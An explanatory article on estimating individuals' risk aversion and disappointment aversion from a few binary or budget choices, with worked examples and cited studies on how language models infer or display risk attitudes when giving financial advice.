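# Inferring a person's risk preferences from a few choices to personalise AI recommendations

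## Risk attitudes, observed choices and personalised advice

A risk attitude is a person's willingness to accept uncertainty about an outcome in return for a better average. It varies from person to person, so sound advice on investments or insurance has to vary too. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same age, income and savings, and each can choose between a certain 35 dollars and an investment that is equally likely to pay 100 dollars or nothing. The investment pays 50 dollars on average. Ana thinks the extra 15 dollars is worth the chance of getting nothing and Ben does not, so the same advice would be wrong for one of them.

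Advisers usually learn a client's risk preferences by asking. Regulators require advice to be suitable, which in practice means basing it on the client's goals, circumstances and stated willingness to take risk. AI advisers rely heavily on the stated willingness. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, described 100 American households to seven current models, changing only the answer to a 0-to-10 question about financial risk. The recommended share of stocks was 48 to 72 percentage points higher for an answer of 10 than for an answer of 0. Yet when a US panel of 3,712 households answered a four-level version of the question twice, two years apart, 41% chose a different level the second time. The 2008 crash happened between the two surveys, so some of those answers probably reflected real changes in preference. *One Size Fits None* (2026) adds that such an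 answer covers willingness to take risk but not the capacity to absorb a loss.

The system can instead use a person's choice history, meaning a few of their past decisions and the options available in each. It has to infer the risk attitude behind those decisions and apply it to decisions it has not seen. This can fail because the choices carry too little information, because the system uses them badly, or because the choices do not express what the person wants. On the last point, Bakshi and colleagues cite psychometric work in which survey answers were more stable over time than behaviour in experimental tasks. However, choices are linked to a theory of decision closely enough to allow calculation.

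### Putting a number on risk aversion

In this literature, a gamble is any option whose payoff depends on chance, so an index fund and an uninsured house both count. A utility function, u, assigns each amount of money a number representing how much the person values it. According to expected utility theory, a person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. Ana's and Ben's investment therefore scores half of u(100) plus half of u(0). If u rises in a straight line, only the average payoff matters and the person is risk-neutral. If u flattens as the amounts grow, the second 50 dollars add less utility than the first 50, and the person will give up some average payoff for safety.

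Utility numbers mean little on their own, so economists translate them back into money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the person values as much as the gamble. It is found by averaging the utilities of the outcomes and then looking up the amount that has that average utility (*Why wait?*, 2026).

Most of the work in this area uses one family of utility functions, with constant relative risk aversion:

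u(z) = (z^(1 - rho) - 1) / (1 - rho)

Rho sets how fast the value of extra money falls as the amount grows. A person with a rho of zero is risk-neutral, and people with a higher rho make safer choices. When rho equals 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of z.

If Ben has a rho of 0.45, the exponent is 0.55, and 100 to the power 0.55 is about 12.6. The constants in the formula cancel when comparing options, so the gamble on 100 or nothing scores half of 12.6, or 6.3. The sure amount that gives 6.3 when raised to the power 0.55 is about 28. Ben would swap the gamble for anything above 28 dollars, so he takes the 35 dollars. Ana, with a rho of 0.2, values the same gamble at about 42 dollars and keeps it.

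"Constant relative" means that the certainty equivalent scales with the payoffs. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, Ben's certainty equivalent also rises tenfold, to about 284. This is a convenient property of the formula, but people may not behave this way. Once rho reaches 1, any chance of ending up with nothing makes a gamble worth nothing under the formula, so *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) applies it only to amounts bounded away from zero.

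### Disappointment aversion

Rho describes choices over small bets poorly. Any smooth utility curve is almost straight over a narrow range, so someone who obeys expected utility should barely mind a small fair bet, whatever their rho, but many people do mind. *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (Gul, 1991) adds one parameter, beta, which puts extra weight on disappointing outcomes. Beta also accommodates the Allais paradox, in which people give up a lot of expected value for certainty in one pair of gambles, then choose the other way in a second pair that expected utility requires them to treat the same way.

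An outcome disappoints, in this model, when it falls below the gamble's own certainty equivalent, a feature that Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) single out when they compare theories of loss. With only two possible outcomes the certainty equivalent always lies between them, so the worse outcome is always the disappointing one. For equal odds the formula is short:

U = [1 / (2 + beta)] × u(better outcome) + [(1 + beta) / (2 + beta)] × u(worse outcome)

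A beta of zero gives each outcome a weight of one half, as in expected utility. A beta of 0.5 gives the better outcome a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. Negative values above minus 1 give the better outcome more weight, and economists call people with such values elation seeking.

Rho and beta affect aversion to small risks differently. Someone with 10,000 dollars, a rho of 0.45 and a beta of zero would pay about 23 cents to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 100 dollars. With a beta of 0.12, the same person would pay nearly 6 dollars. Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, show that the amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk rises in proportion to the risk's size through beta, but only with the square of its size through rho. Ang, Bekaert and Liu (2005), in *Why stocks may disappoint*, found that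 moderate differences in these parameters can determine whether an investor should hold a fair amount of stock or none.

### What a choice reveals

In the revealed preference approach, if a person picks one option when they could have afforded another, economists infer that the person likes the first at least as much as the second. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) state in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* that a set of choices fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when no chain of these comparisons contradicts another comparison. This consistency test is weak when there are few choices. Choi and colleagues simulated people who chose at random, and a fifth of them looked perfectly consistent over 10 choices, about 4% over 25, and none over 50.

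How much we can learn about rho and beta from a choice depends on its form. A binary choice, such as Ben's between 35 dollars and the gamble, shows only whether his certainty equivalent is above or below 35 dollars. A budget choice, in which a person divides a fixed sum between two assets that each pay in only one of two possible states, gives more information. Suppose the two states are equally likely, the budget is 100 dollars, a unit of asset A costs 2.50 dollars and a unit of asset B costs 5 dollars, and each unit pays one dollar if its state occurs. Putting everything into A buys 40 units and gives the highest average payoff, but with an even chance of getting nothing. Buying 13.3 units of each removes the risk. The person can also choose any mix between these two, and the mix they choose depends on both parameters. The table applies the formulas above to Ana, to Ben, and to two people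 who share Ben's rho but not his beta.

| Person | rho | beta | Sure value of the 100-or-nothing gamble | Units of A bought | Units of B bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0 | 42 | 37.6 | 1.2 |
| Ben | 0.45 | 0 | 28 | 28.0 | 6.0 |
| Disappointment averse | 0.45 | 0.5 | 19 | 19.5 | 10.3 |
| Elation seeking | 0.45 | -0.5 | 48 | 36.6 | 1.7 |

Disappointment aversion also produces a distinctive pattern of choices. Someone with a beta of 0.5 buys equal amounts of both assets whenever the more expensive one costs less than 1.5 times as much as the other. A risk-averse person who follows expected utility does that only when the prices are equal.

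Some budget choices are mistakes at any values of rho and beta. If Ben bought 8 units of the cheap asset and 16 of the expensive one, he would have an even chance of receiving 8 or 16 dollars. Swapping the two quantities would give him the same chances and leave 20 dollars unspent. His original purchase is a dominated choice, which means that an available alternative is better for anyone who prefers more money. Dominated choices are useful to researchers because differences in taste can't explain them.

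Risk preferences vary from person to person. Choi and colleagues gave 93 students and staff at Berkeley 50 budget choices each, then estimated both parameters for the 80 whose choices they could fit with the model. The middle half of these 80 had a rho between 0.23 and 0.88. Some participants always played safe, and others switched between full safety and full risk as the prices changed.

### From choices to beliefs about a person

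A handful of choices will rarely settle on one pair of values, so it makes sense to hold a probability for each. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes this as a standard approach for a system that personalises: keep a model of the user's utility and update it as choices come in. Bayes' rule gives the update. Writing theta for a candidate pair of rho and beta,

P(theta | choices) = P(choices | theta) × P(theta) / P(choices)

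P(theta) is the prior, the probability of that pair before seeing the choices. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability after seeing them. P(choices | theta) is the probability that a person with those preferences would make those choices. It has to allow for choice noise, the slips and inattention unrelated to preferences. Suppose an adviser thinks a new client is equally likely to resemble Ana or Ben, and that people pick the option they prefer nine times in ten. If the client takes the sure 35, the probability that the client resembles Ben rises from 50% to 90%, and 90% becomes the prior for the next choice.

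This machinery is not explicit in a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a vast body of text and then trained further to act as an assistant. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in emphasis from what models learn in training to what they learn while answering queries. The classic demonstration of the latter is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which put worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into GPT-3's prompt. Performance rose without any change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and larger models gained more from the examples.

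In-context inference about a person uses that person's choices as the examples. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) gave the model a table of a customer's past budget choices, with the prices and the amounts bought, followed by 25 new pairs of prices and an instruction to recommend what the customer would like most. The prompt never mentioned rho, beta or any theory. The researchers varied the history from 1 to 125 choices and could judge what the model inferred only from its recommendations. A model might carry out something close to Bayes' rule, copy the nearest past choice, or fall back on a stock assumption. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, report that models choosing flights for a user often fall back on the assumption that everybody wants the cheapest ticket.

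### The model's attitude and the user's

Language models also have risk attitudes of their own, in the sense that their choices between gambles follow a pattern. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or none and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of about 7.6 tokens. By GPT-5.6 the figure had risen to 9.5, the score a risk-neutral chooser would get on that scale of whole tokens. The researchers argue that this is probably because newer models calculate the average payoff and follow it.

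When the prompt said that the tokens were for a human, five of nine models became more cautious. Moonshot's Kimi K3 dropped from 9.6 to 7.8, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 9.1 to 8.0. The other four, including GPT-5.6, hardly changed. The prompt contained nothing about the particular human, so the added caution was a guess about people in general and doesn't show that those models are more considerate advisers. That caution would suit Ben better than Ana. Users also can't count on finding a model whose risk attitude matches their own. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models with 100 people and found that the models fell within a narrower range.

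Models can act out a risk attitude that someone names for them. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) told GPT-4o, an older model, that it was a risk-averse individual, and it scored an average of 11 on a broker's questionnaire. When they told it that it was risk-seeking, its average was 39. But a choice history doesn't name the person's attitude, and inferring that attitude is the hard part. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's own budget choices were more consistent than those of 347 Americans, but this consistency doesn't show whether it could learn what any one of those Americans wanted.

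This makes the inference a question of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals of the people they serve. Mikaelson and colleagues describe an agent as misaligned if its risk attitude does not fit its user's goals, whether it is too bold or too cautious. Misaligned advice can still look reasonable. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5, given no choice history, recommends whatever maximises the expected return. In the budget choice above, that means telling Ben to buy 40 units of the cheap asset and none of the other. The advice is coherent, and its average payoff is 20 dollars, compared with 17 for his own best choice. But Ben would value the recommended portfolio the same as about 11 dollars for certain, and his own choice the same as about 15, so following the advice would mean a welfare loss of roughly a quarter. Buying the same amount of each asset would also have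 been better for him than following the advice.

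## What one choice reveals about risk aversion, and what it leaves open

An adviser that has seen none of Ben's choices has to guess his rho. Even one choice narrows the range.

### A binary choice gives a bound

Suppose Ben chooses a certain 40 dollars over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The gamble is then worth at most 40 dollars to him. Under expected utility, its certainty equivalent is 100 × 0.5^(1/(1 - rho)), which is below 40 when rho is above about 0.24. Ben's rho could therefore be 0.25 or 0.95. If he then prefers the same gamble to a certain 25 dollars, his rho must also be below 0.5.

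These limits assume a beta of zero. With disappointment aversion, the certainty equivalent becomes 100 × [1/(2 + beta)]^(1/(1 - rho)). Someone with a rho of zero and a beta of 0.5 values the gamble at 40 dollars. With a slightly higher beta and the same rho, they would take the sure money even though their utility curve is a straight line. Ben's choice rules out some combinations of rho and beta, but we can't tell from it which of the two made him cautious.

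Economists often ask for a series of binary choices to tighten the bounds. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people ten choices between a safer gamble paying 2.00 or 1.60 dollars and a riskier one paying 3.85 or 0.10. The chance of each gamble's higher payoff rose from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the last, so a consistent person starts with the safer gamble and switches once. Again assuming expected utility, the row where they switch gives an interval for rho. Ana would make five safe choices, which puts her rho between 0.15 and 0.41, and Ben would make six, which puts his between 0.41 and 0.68. When the small payoffs were real, three quarters of the participants made four, five or six safe choices, so most people fell into one of three groups.

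### A budget choice gives an equation

One budget choice can be enough to calculate a value for rho. The calculation requires a demand rule, which specifies how much of each asset a person with a given rho and beta would buy.

Call the cheaper asset A and the more expensive one B, with prices pA and pB, and let xA and xB be the units bought. The two states are equally likely. Buying more of B than of A would be a dominated choice, so B provides the worse outcome and its utility gets the extra weight. Leaving out the denominator 2 + beta, which affects both terms equally, the person maximises

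u(xA) + (1 + beta) × u(xB)

while spending exactly 100 dollars. Now consider moving one dollar from B to A. The dollar buys 1/pA more units of A, and each adds xA^(-rho) to utility, which is the slope of u at xA. It also means 1/pB fewer units of B, and each of those was contributing (1 + beta) × xB^(-rho). If the gain were larger than the loss, the person would move the dollar. If it were smaller, they would move a dollar the other way. At the best mix, the two are equal:

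xA^(-rho) / pA = (1 + beta) × xB^(-rho) / pB

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the demand rule:

ln(xA/xB) = -(1/rho) × [ln(pA/pB) + ln(1 + beta)]

Since A is cheaper, ln(pA/pB) is negative, and the minus sign in front turns it into a preference for A. A higher rho or beta brings the two holdings closer together. The size of the budget doesn't appear because risk aversion in this model is relative to the amounts at stake. Seeing the same person choose again with both prices doubled would therefore only serve to check the model.

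If the adviser already knows that beta is zero, one choice is enough to calculate rho. In the earlier example, Ben bought 28 units of A at 2.50 dollars and 6 units of B at 5 dollars, so his rho is ln(2) divided by ln(28/6), or 0.45.

### Equal holdings and corners

The rule breaks down when beta is positive and the prices are close, because following it would mean buying more of the expensive asset. The person buys equal amounts instead. At equal holdings the slope of u is the same for both assets, so rho cancels out of the comparison. Moving a dollar from B to A gains 1/pA and loses (1 + beta)/pB, which is worthwhile only if B costs more than 1 + beta times as much as A. A graph of holdings against prices is therefore flat around equal prices, and the width of the flat stretch depends only on beta.

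If someone buys equal amounts when one asset costs 4% more than the other, their beta is at least 0.04. The choice gives no upper limit on beta and no information about rho.

Elation seekers have no flat stretch because their beta is negative, which makes ln(1 + beta) negative and their holdings unequal even at equal prices. At equal prices, a person with a rho of 0.45 and a beta of -0.5 wants 4.7 times as much of one asset as of the other, and doesn't mind which. With a rho of 0.2 and a beta of -0.9, the ratio is 100,000 to 1, which in practice is a corner choice, with the whole budget in one asset.

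The formula never predicts a corner when rho is above zero, because the first tiny amount of an asset adds utility at an unlimited rate. Choi and colleagues therefore treat a corner as a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as do Kim and colleagues. A corner choice then means only that the person's ideal ratio is at least that large. If someone with a beta of zero spends everything on A at prices of 2 and 6 dollars, their rho is below about 0.16.

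### Two people who buy the same thing

Even a choice that avoids corners and equal splits leaves a gap when both parameters are unknown. Take Carla, who has a rho of 0.45 and a beta of 0.1. These are ordinary values, close to the medians of 0.451 and 0.121 that Kim and colleagues estimated from the Berkeley data of Choi and colleagues. At prices of 2 and 6 dollars, the demand rule gives

ln(xA/xB) = (1/0.45) × [ln(3) - ln(1.1)] = 2.23

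so she wants 9.3 times as much of A as of B. With 100 dollars, that is about 37.8 units of A and 4.1 of B.

Dan has a beta of zero and a rho of about 0.49. His ratio is ln(3)/0.49, which also comes to 2.23, so he buys exactly what Carla buys. Measuring the purchase more precisely wouldn't help tell them apart, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. Every pair of beta and rho that satisfies ln(1 + beta) = 1.10 - 2.23 × rho leads to the same purchase, including some pairs that describe very different people. The table shows what four of them would buy if the prices were 4 and 5 dollars instead.

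| Person | rho | beta | Units of A | Units of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elation seeking | 0.80 | -0.5 | 17.9 | 5.7 | 3.13 |
| Dan | 0.49 | 0 | 13.9 | 8.9 | 1.57 |
| Carla | 0.45 | 0.1 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 1.33 |
| Strongly disappointment averse | 0.31 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.00 |

How much the ambiguity matters depends on which people the adviser confuses. If it mistook Carla for Dan and recommended his portfolio at the new prices, her welfare loss would be less than 0.2%, too small to worry about. If it recommended the elation seeker's portfolio to the strongly disappointment-averse person, the loss would be about 9%. A sensible prior would help, because betas as extreme as 0.5 or -0.5 are less common than Carla's or Dan's.

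### Which prices separate rho from beta

A second choice can determine both rho and beta. On a graph of the log of the holdings ratio against the log of the price ratio, ln(pB/pA), the demand rule is a straight line, so two points are enough to fix it. Its slope is 1/rho, and it crosses zero at ln(1 + beta). When prices change from 4 and 5 dollars to 2 and 6 dollars, the log price ratio rises from 0.223 to 1.099, and Carla's log holdings ratio rises from 0.284 to 2.230. The slope is therefore 2.22, so rho is 0.45. The line crosses zero at a log price ratio of 0.095, which is the log of 1.1, so beta is 0.1. Rounding her purchases to a tenth of a unit barely changes these results.

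This works only if the two price ratios differ and neither choice is a corner or an equal split. If the second pair of prices had been 4.80 and 5 dollars, Carla would have bought equal amounts. The adviser could then have concluded only that her beta is at least 0.04 and her rho at most 0.47, which would still rule out Dan's values.

Nearly equal prices are useful for finding beta because rho has little effect on choices there. At prices of 2 and 6, Carla's disappointment aversion offsets less than a tenth of the log price ratio, while at 4 and 5 it offsets more than 40%. Very unequal prices also separate Carla from Dan in principle, but the difference can be too small to detect when choices are noisy. At prices of 1 and 10 dollars, she would hold 0.7 units of B and he would hold 0.9, a difference that a slip of the mouse could hide.

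Random prices often don't help, because they rarely fall within Carla's flat stretch. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, a computer drew each budget at random, provided that the person could buy at most 100 units of either asset and at least 50 of the cheaper one. If the draws are spread evenly over the budgets that meet these conditions, the prices have a 1 - 1/1.1, or about 9%, chance of falling within the flat stretch. Kim and colleagues drew each price between 1 and 10 dollars and required the higher to be at least 5, which gives about 10%. Under either rule, a history of five choices has roughly a 60% chance of including no prices in that stretch. With 25 choices, the chance is still 6 to 9%.

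A researcher who wants to know beta can choose the prices instead. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, gave every participant the same 22 budgets and made the prices fairly close in 10 of them to find out about disappointment aversion and elation seeking. An adviser working from a client's real purchases can't set the prices, and may learn little about beta even from a long record if the prices were far apart.

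### The Berkeley experiment

Much of the work on language models borrows its task and parameter values from an experiment by Choi and colleagues. Participants saw each budget as a straight line on a screen, where every point was a possible division of tokens between two accounts, and clicked on the point they wanted. The computer then picked one account at random, and the participant earned the tokens in it. After 50 rounds, participants were paid for one round chosen at random, at 50 cents per token. Earnings averaged about 19 dollars on top of a 5-dollar fee. For 47 of the 93 participants, the accounts were equally likely to pay, as in the examples here. For the rest, one account was twice as likely to pay as the other.

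One participant nearly always spent equal amounts on the two accounts, as someone with a rho of 1 and a beta of zero would. When GPT-5 has no choice history, it recommends always putting everything into the cheaper account, but no participant facing equal odds always did that.

Before estimating preferences, the researchers excluded nine people whose choices were too inconsistent and four who followed simple patterns that the model couldn't describe. Among the 38 who remained in the equal-odds group, the median rho was 0.44, and the middle half ranged from 0.17 to 0.79. The median beta was 0.18, with the middle half between 0 and 0.48. Across all 80 people in both groups, the estimates of rho and beta were uncorrelated, so an adviser could not predict one from the other.

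### Fitting many choices at once

With 50 choices from a real person, no single rho and beta will match every one, so the researchers looked for the pair that came closest. Their method is nonlinear least squares. For a candidate pair, the demand rule predicts the log holdings ratio in each round, including the flat stretch and the corners. The computer subtracts the prediction from the observed value, squares the difference and adds up the squares:

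sum over choices of [observed ln(xA/xB) - predicted ln(xA/xB)]²

It then searches for the rho and beta that minimise this total. Kim and colleagues use the same procedure for parameter recovery, with a model's recommendations in place of a person's choices.

Using logarithms gives corner choices a lot of influence. A corner counts as a log ratio of 6.9, so predicting a ratio of 10 to 1 where the person chose a corner adds about 21 to the total. Predicting Dan's holdings at prices of 4 and 5 dollars when the person chose Carla's adds about 0.03. One badly predicted corner can therefore add as much to the total as 700 of the small differences that distinguish Carla from Dan. However, three quarters of the 80 participants made fewer than five corner choices.

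A few unusual choices can pull the estimates far off, as happened with the participant who spent equal amounts of money on both accounts. A rho of 1 and a beta of zero would describe nearly all of this person's decisions, but least squares gave a rho of 0.28 and a beta of 0.64. Both pairs predict twice as many units of the cheaper asset when the other costs twice as much. When the other costs three times as much, the person's actual pattern is to hold three times as many units, but the estimates predict more than eight times as many. Choi and colleagues say that this was the only case in which the method found a flat stretch that wasn't there, and that it more often missed one that plainly was. For example, another participant held nearly equal amounts when prices were similar and bought only one asset otherwise. The fitted beta was only 0.04, which left most of the equal splits unexplained.

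### Rules of thumb that look like preferences

Three of the four people set aside for their simple patterns kept at least ten tokens in each account and put everything else into the cheaper one. This is a sensible rule for someone who wants a guaranteed minimum and is happy to gamble with the rest, but no combination of rho and beta produces it. Halevy and colleagues found that for choices of this kind, least squares gives a beta of about -0.91 and a rho of about 1.55. Taken at face value, these numbers describe an extreme thrill-seeker whose utility curve also flattens very fast. An adviser that used them to choose between other gambles would be relying on an artefact of the estimation method.

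The consistency test doesn't catch this problem because it doesn't measure how well two parameters describe a person's choices. One of the three rule-followers made 50 choices without a single contradiction, yet Halevy and colleagues calculated that, under even the best-fitting rho and beta, this person was wasting about 13% of the budget. For another participant, who contradicted themselves 114 times, the figure was under 6%.

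Kim and colleagues had a similar difficulty fitting GPT-5's recommendations. In one case the model recommended nearly equal amounts at every price, and the least-squares fit gave an almost infinite rho with a beta near zero. A very large beta would have fitted equally well. Recovered parameters summarise behaviour under an assumed formula, so when that behaviour comes from a rule of thumb, it makes sense to look at the plotted choices too.

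Halevy and colleagues propose a different way to fit the parameters. For each choice, they calculate how much of the budget the person could have saved while still reaching the same utility, according to the candidate rho and beta. They then choose the pair that implies the least waste. To compare this method with least squares, they gave 203 people the 22 budget choices, fitted the parameters both ways on the spot, and then offered each person nine pairs of portfolios that the two fits ranked differently. The least-waste method predicted 54% of these choices, a small advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. It predicted 62.5% among the 29 people both methods classed as elation seeking. For 21 of those 29, least squares had given the more negative beta. For people with a positive beta, the choice of method made little difference to the predictions.

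It makes more difference to the parameters themselves. The table compares four sets of medians from the equal-odds half of the Berkeley experiment.

| Method | Median beta | Median rho |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: least squares on log ratios, no negative betas | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Kim and colleagues: the same, with negative betas allowed | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Halevy and colleagues: least squares on quantities | 0.17 | 0.58 |
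| Halevy and colleagues: least waste | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Part of the variation arises because Halevy and colleagues included the people whom the original study left out. But the two rows from their paper use the same 47 people, and the median beta nearly doubles from one to the other while rho falls by more than a third. As with Carla and Dan, more of one parameter can stand in for less of the other. Overall caution is easier to measure than its two components. When Choi and colleagues combined rho and beta into a single index of risk aversion, it correlated strongly with the rho they estimated by assuming expected utility.

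All of these methods assume the formula. Without it, infinitely many utility functions would fit two choices, and more data does not automatically solve the problem. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that utility functions fitted to more and more of a person's choices can still converge on the wrong function, even when the theory allows only one right answer. It also proves that the right function can be recovered from enough choices when the options are amounts of money and people prefer more to less. That result helps when a person has a long history of choices, but an adviser with five choices has to assume a formula or something like it. In practice, this assumption may reduce accuracy only slightly. *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction* (Zrill, 2024) compared a popular parametric model of risky choice with predictions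 that assumed no particular formula, and found that the parametric model was almost as accurate.

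## How many choices are needed when people choose inconsistently

Until now Ana, Ben and Carla have always taken the option they liked best, but real people often don't. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) cites experiments in which people faced the same pair of gambles twice and made the same choice only 75 to 85% of the time. If the chance of a slip were the same every time, people would be picking the option they prefer about 85 to 92% of the time. So when a choice looks out of character, the adviser may have misjudged the client, or the client may have slipped.

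### Choice noise and the logit rule

Slips are more likely when the options are close in value. Researchers usually express this with the logit rule:

P(safe option) = 1 / (1 + exp(-theta × D))

D is how much more the person values the safe option than the risky one, and theta is how consistently the person chooses. At a theta of zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option, while at a very high theta they almost never pick the one they value less. The rule keeps theta fixed, although consistency varies with the task and the person.

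D can be measured in money or utility, but money is easier to follow. Ben values the even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at about 28 dollars and Ana values it at about 42, so a sure 35 dollars is worth 7 dollars more than the gamble to Ben and 7 dollars less to Ana. With a theta of 0.125 per dollar, Ben takes the 35 dollars about 70% of the time and Ana about 30%. Both often choose the option they value less because the two options are close in value to them.

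Clients would slip less often on an easier question, but the adviser would learn less from their answers. If the sure amount were 10 dollars, Ben would take the gamble 91% of the time and Ana 98%, so seeing a client take it would hardly help the adviser tell whether the client is more like Ben or Ana.

### Four safe choices out of five

Suppose a new client answers five questions as difficult as the one about 35 dollars and picks the safe option in four of them. On such questions, a cautious client like Ben picks the safe option 70% of the time, and a bold client like Ana picks it 30% of the time. A cautious client is therefore 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely as a bold one to make a safe choice, and a bold client is 2.33 times as likely as a cautious one to make a risky choice. The new client's one risky choice cancels one of the safe ones, and the remaining three give odds of 2.33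 cubed, or about 12.7 to 1, that the client is cautious.

Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the prior odds. If the adviser first thought the two types were equally likely, the posterior probability that the client is cautious is 93%. If only one client in ten is cautious, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same five choices raise the probability to only 59%.

The odds here depend only on the difference between the number of safe and risky choices, not on the percentage that were safe. A client who picked the safe option 14 times out of 25 would also have made three more safe choices than risky ones, so the adviser's odds would be the same, 12.7 to 1.

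The simplest method is to classify clients by the option they chose more often. This is wrong 30% of the time after one choice, 16% after five and 2% after 25. When the two types are equally common, no other method has a lower error rate, because Bayes' rule gives the same classification. A language model that knew nothing else about these clients would therefore also misjudge about one in six of them after five choices, however well it reasoned. An adviser who kept asking until a client had chosen one option four more times than the other would need nine or ten questions on average, and would then be 97% sure.

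These numbers depend heavily on how often people choose against their own preference. If both types picked their preferred option 90% of the time, four safe choices out of five would give odds of 729 to 1 that the person prefers the safe option, and going by the majority of five choices would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Even noisy budget choices can be more informative than binary ones. Suppose asset B costs twice as much as asset A and the adviser knows that beta is zero. Ben wants 4.7 times as much of A as of B, and Ana wants 32 times as much. Suppose also that noise typically multiplies or divides the intended ratio by about 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in its logarithm), and that the adviser picks the person whose intended ratio is closer to the observed one on the log scale. After a single choice, the adviser would confuse Ana and Ben about 3% of the time, an error rate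 nearly as low as after 25 of the binary choices. With twice as much noise on the log scale, the error rate would be 17%, about the same as after five binary choices.

### Estimating rho from sixty choices

Advisers don't usually know that a client is one of two types, and they don't know theta either. Olschewski and colleagues used simulations to test how well researchers can estimate both risk aversion and consistency from one person's choices. Published experiments have used between 10 and 180 choices per person. The simulations used 60, from a simulated person who chose the better option about 80% of the time.

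The researchers estimated the two parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. They repeated this 10,000 times with three ways of picking the pairs of gambles. In the terms used here, one simulated person had a rho of 0.2, the same as Ana.

| Pairs of gambles | Average error in rho | Range of 95% of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.42 | -1.33 to 0.76 |
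| Random, but with no dominated options and fairly similar average payoffs | 0.17 | -0.28 to 0.60 |
| Chosen so that very cautious and very bold people would answer differently | 0.09 | -0.07 to 0.44 |

With random pairs, the estimate could make Ana look strongly risk-seeking or far more cautious than Ben. Even with the best pairs, it could make her look slightly risk-seeking or almost as cautious as Ben.

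Many pairs of gambles reveal little about risk aversion because nearly everybody prefers the same option. Olschewski and colleagues give an example from a widely used set. One gamble pays 18 with a 37% chance and 41 otherwise, and the other pays 8 with a 2% chance and 56 otherwise. A mildly risk-averse person and a mildly risk-seeking one both prefer the second gamble, which almost always pays 56. With suitable values of theta, the model predicts that each will choose it 74% of the time. The same two sets of parameters also both predict 63% for another pair from the set. More questions like these would mostly provide information about noise.

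Sixty different pairs gave estimates at least as accurate as 15 pairs shown four times each, even when estimating how consistently a person chooses. A researcher would need about 180 of the best pairs to reduce the typical error to about 5% of the risk parameter, which for Ana would be 0.04. With the other two kinds of pairs, no realistic number of choices would be enough.

When the estimated rho was too high, the estimated theta tended to be too high as well, with a correlation of about 0.7. A higher rho makes the differences in utility smaller, so it takes a higher theta to explain the same choices. Converting utilities back into money, or rescaling them in other ways, removed most of the correlation and gave much better estimates of theta, but did not improve the estimates of rho.

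Without rescaling, the average estimate of theta was too high by about 40% with the best pairs and by more than 400% with random ones. An adviser who trusted such an estimate would think slips were rarer than they are and infer too much from each choice.

### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

Most researchers apply the logit rule to utilities rather than money. This gives a random utility model, in which the person picks the option with the higher utility after random noise is added to each. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that such a model can predict that a more risk-averse person is more likely to choose the riskier option.

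Their example is a choice between a sure 5 dollars and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with a 10% chance and 1 dollar otherwise. People prefer the gamble if their rho is below 0.19 and the sure 5 dollars if it is above. The predicted chance of gambling should keep falling as rho rises, but with a theta of 1, it falls only until rho reaches about 0.75 and then rises again.

| rho | Predicted chance of taking the gamble |
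|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

At a high rho, the utility curve is so flat that 5 dollars and 60 dollars have nearly the same utility. D shrinks towards zero, so the logit rule predicts that a very cautious person will choose either option with nearly equal probability, as if almost indifferent between them.

This means that a person who takes the gamble a quarter of the time could have a rho of about 0.5 or about 1.2, and the choice frequency doesn't show which. It also limits how much risk aversion the estimator can find, however cautious the person is. Larger payoffs make this worse by moving the turning point down from 0.75 towards 0.19.

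Apesteguia and Ballester fix this by putting the noise in rho instead. In their random parameter model, a person's rho varies a little from one choice to the next, and the person always picks the better option given their rho at that moment. They gamble whenever that rho is below 0.19, so the probability of gambling always falls as their usual rho rises. When Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to the choices of 253 people, the standard model gave a rho of 0.66 and theirs gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

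The remedy, a random parameter model, does not allow for dominated choices, because no value of rho would justify one. A single such choice in a client's history would therefore rule out every candidate rho. Olschewski and colleagues note this problem and mention newer versions that add a second source of error. Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, objects to using random parameter models to judge how well off people are. Monroe constructs a series of trades that leaves someone with strictly less than before, and shows that such a model can classify the result as a gain.

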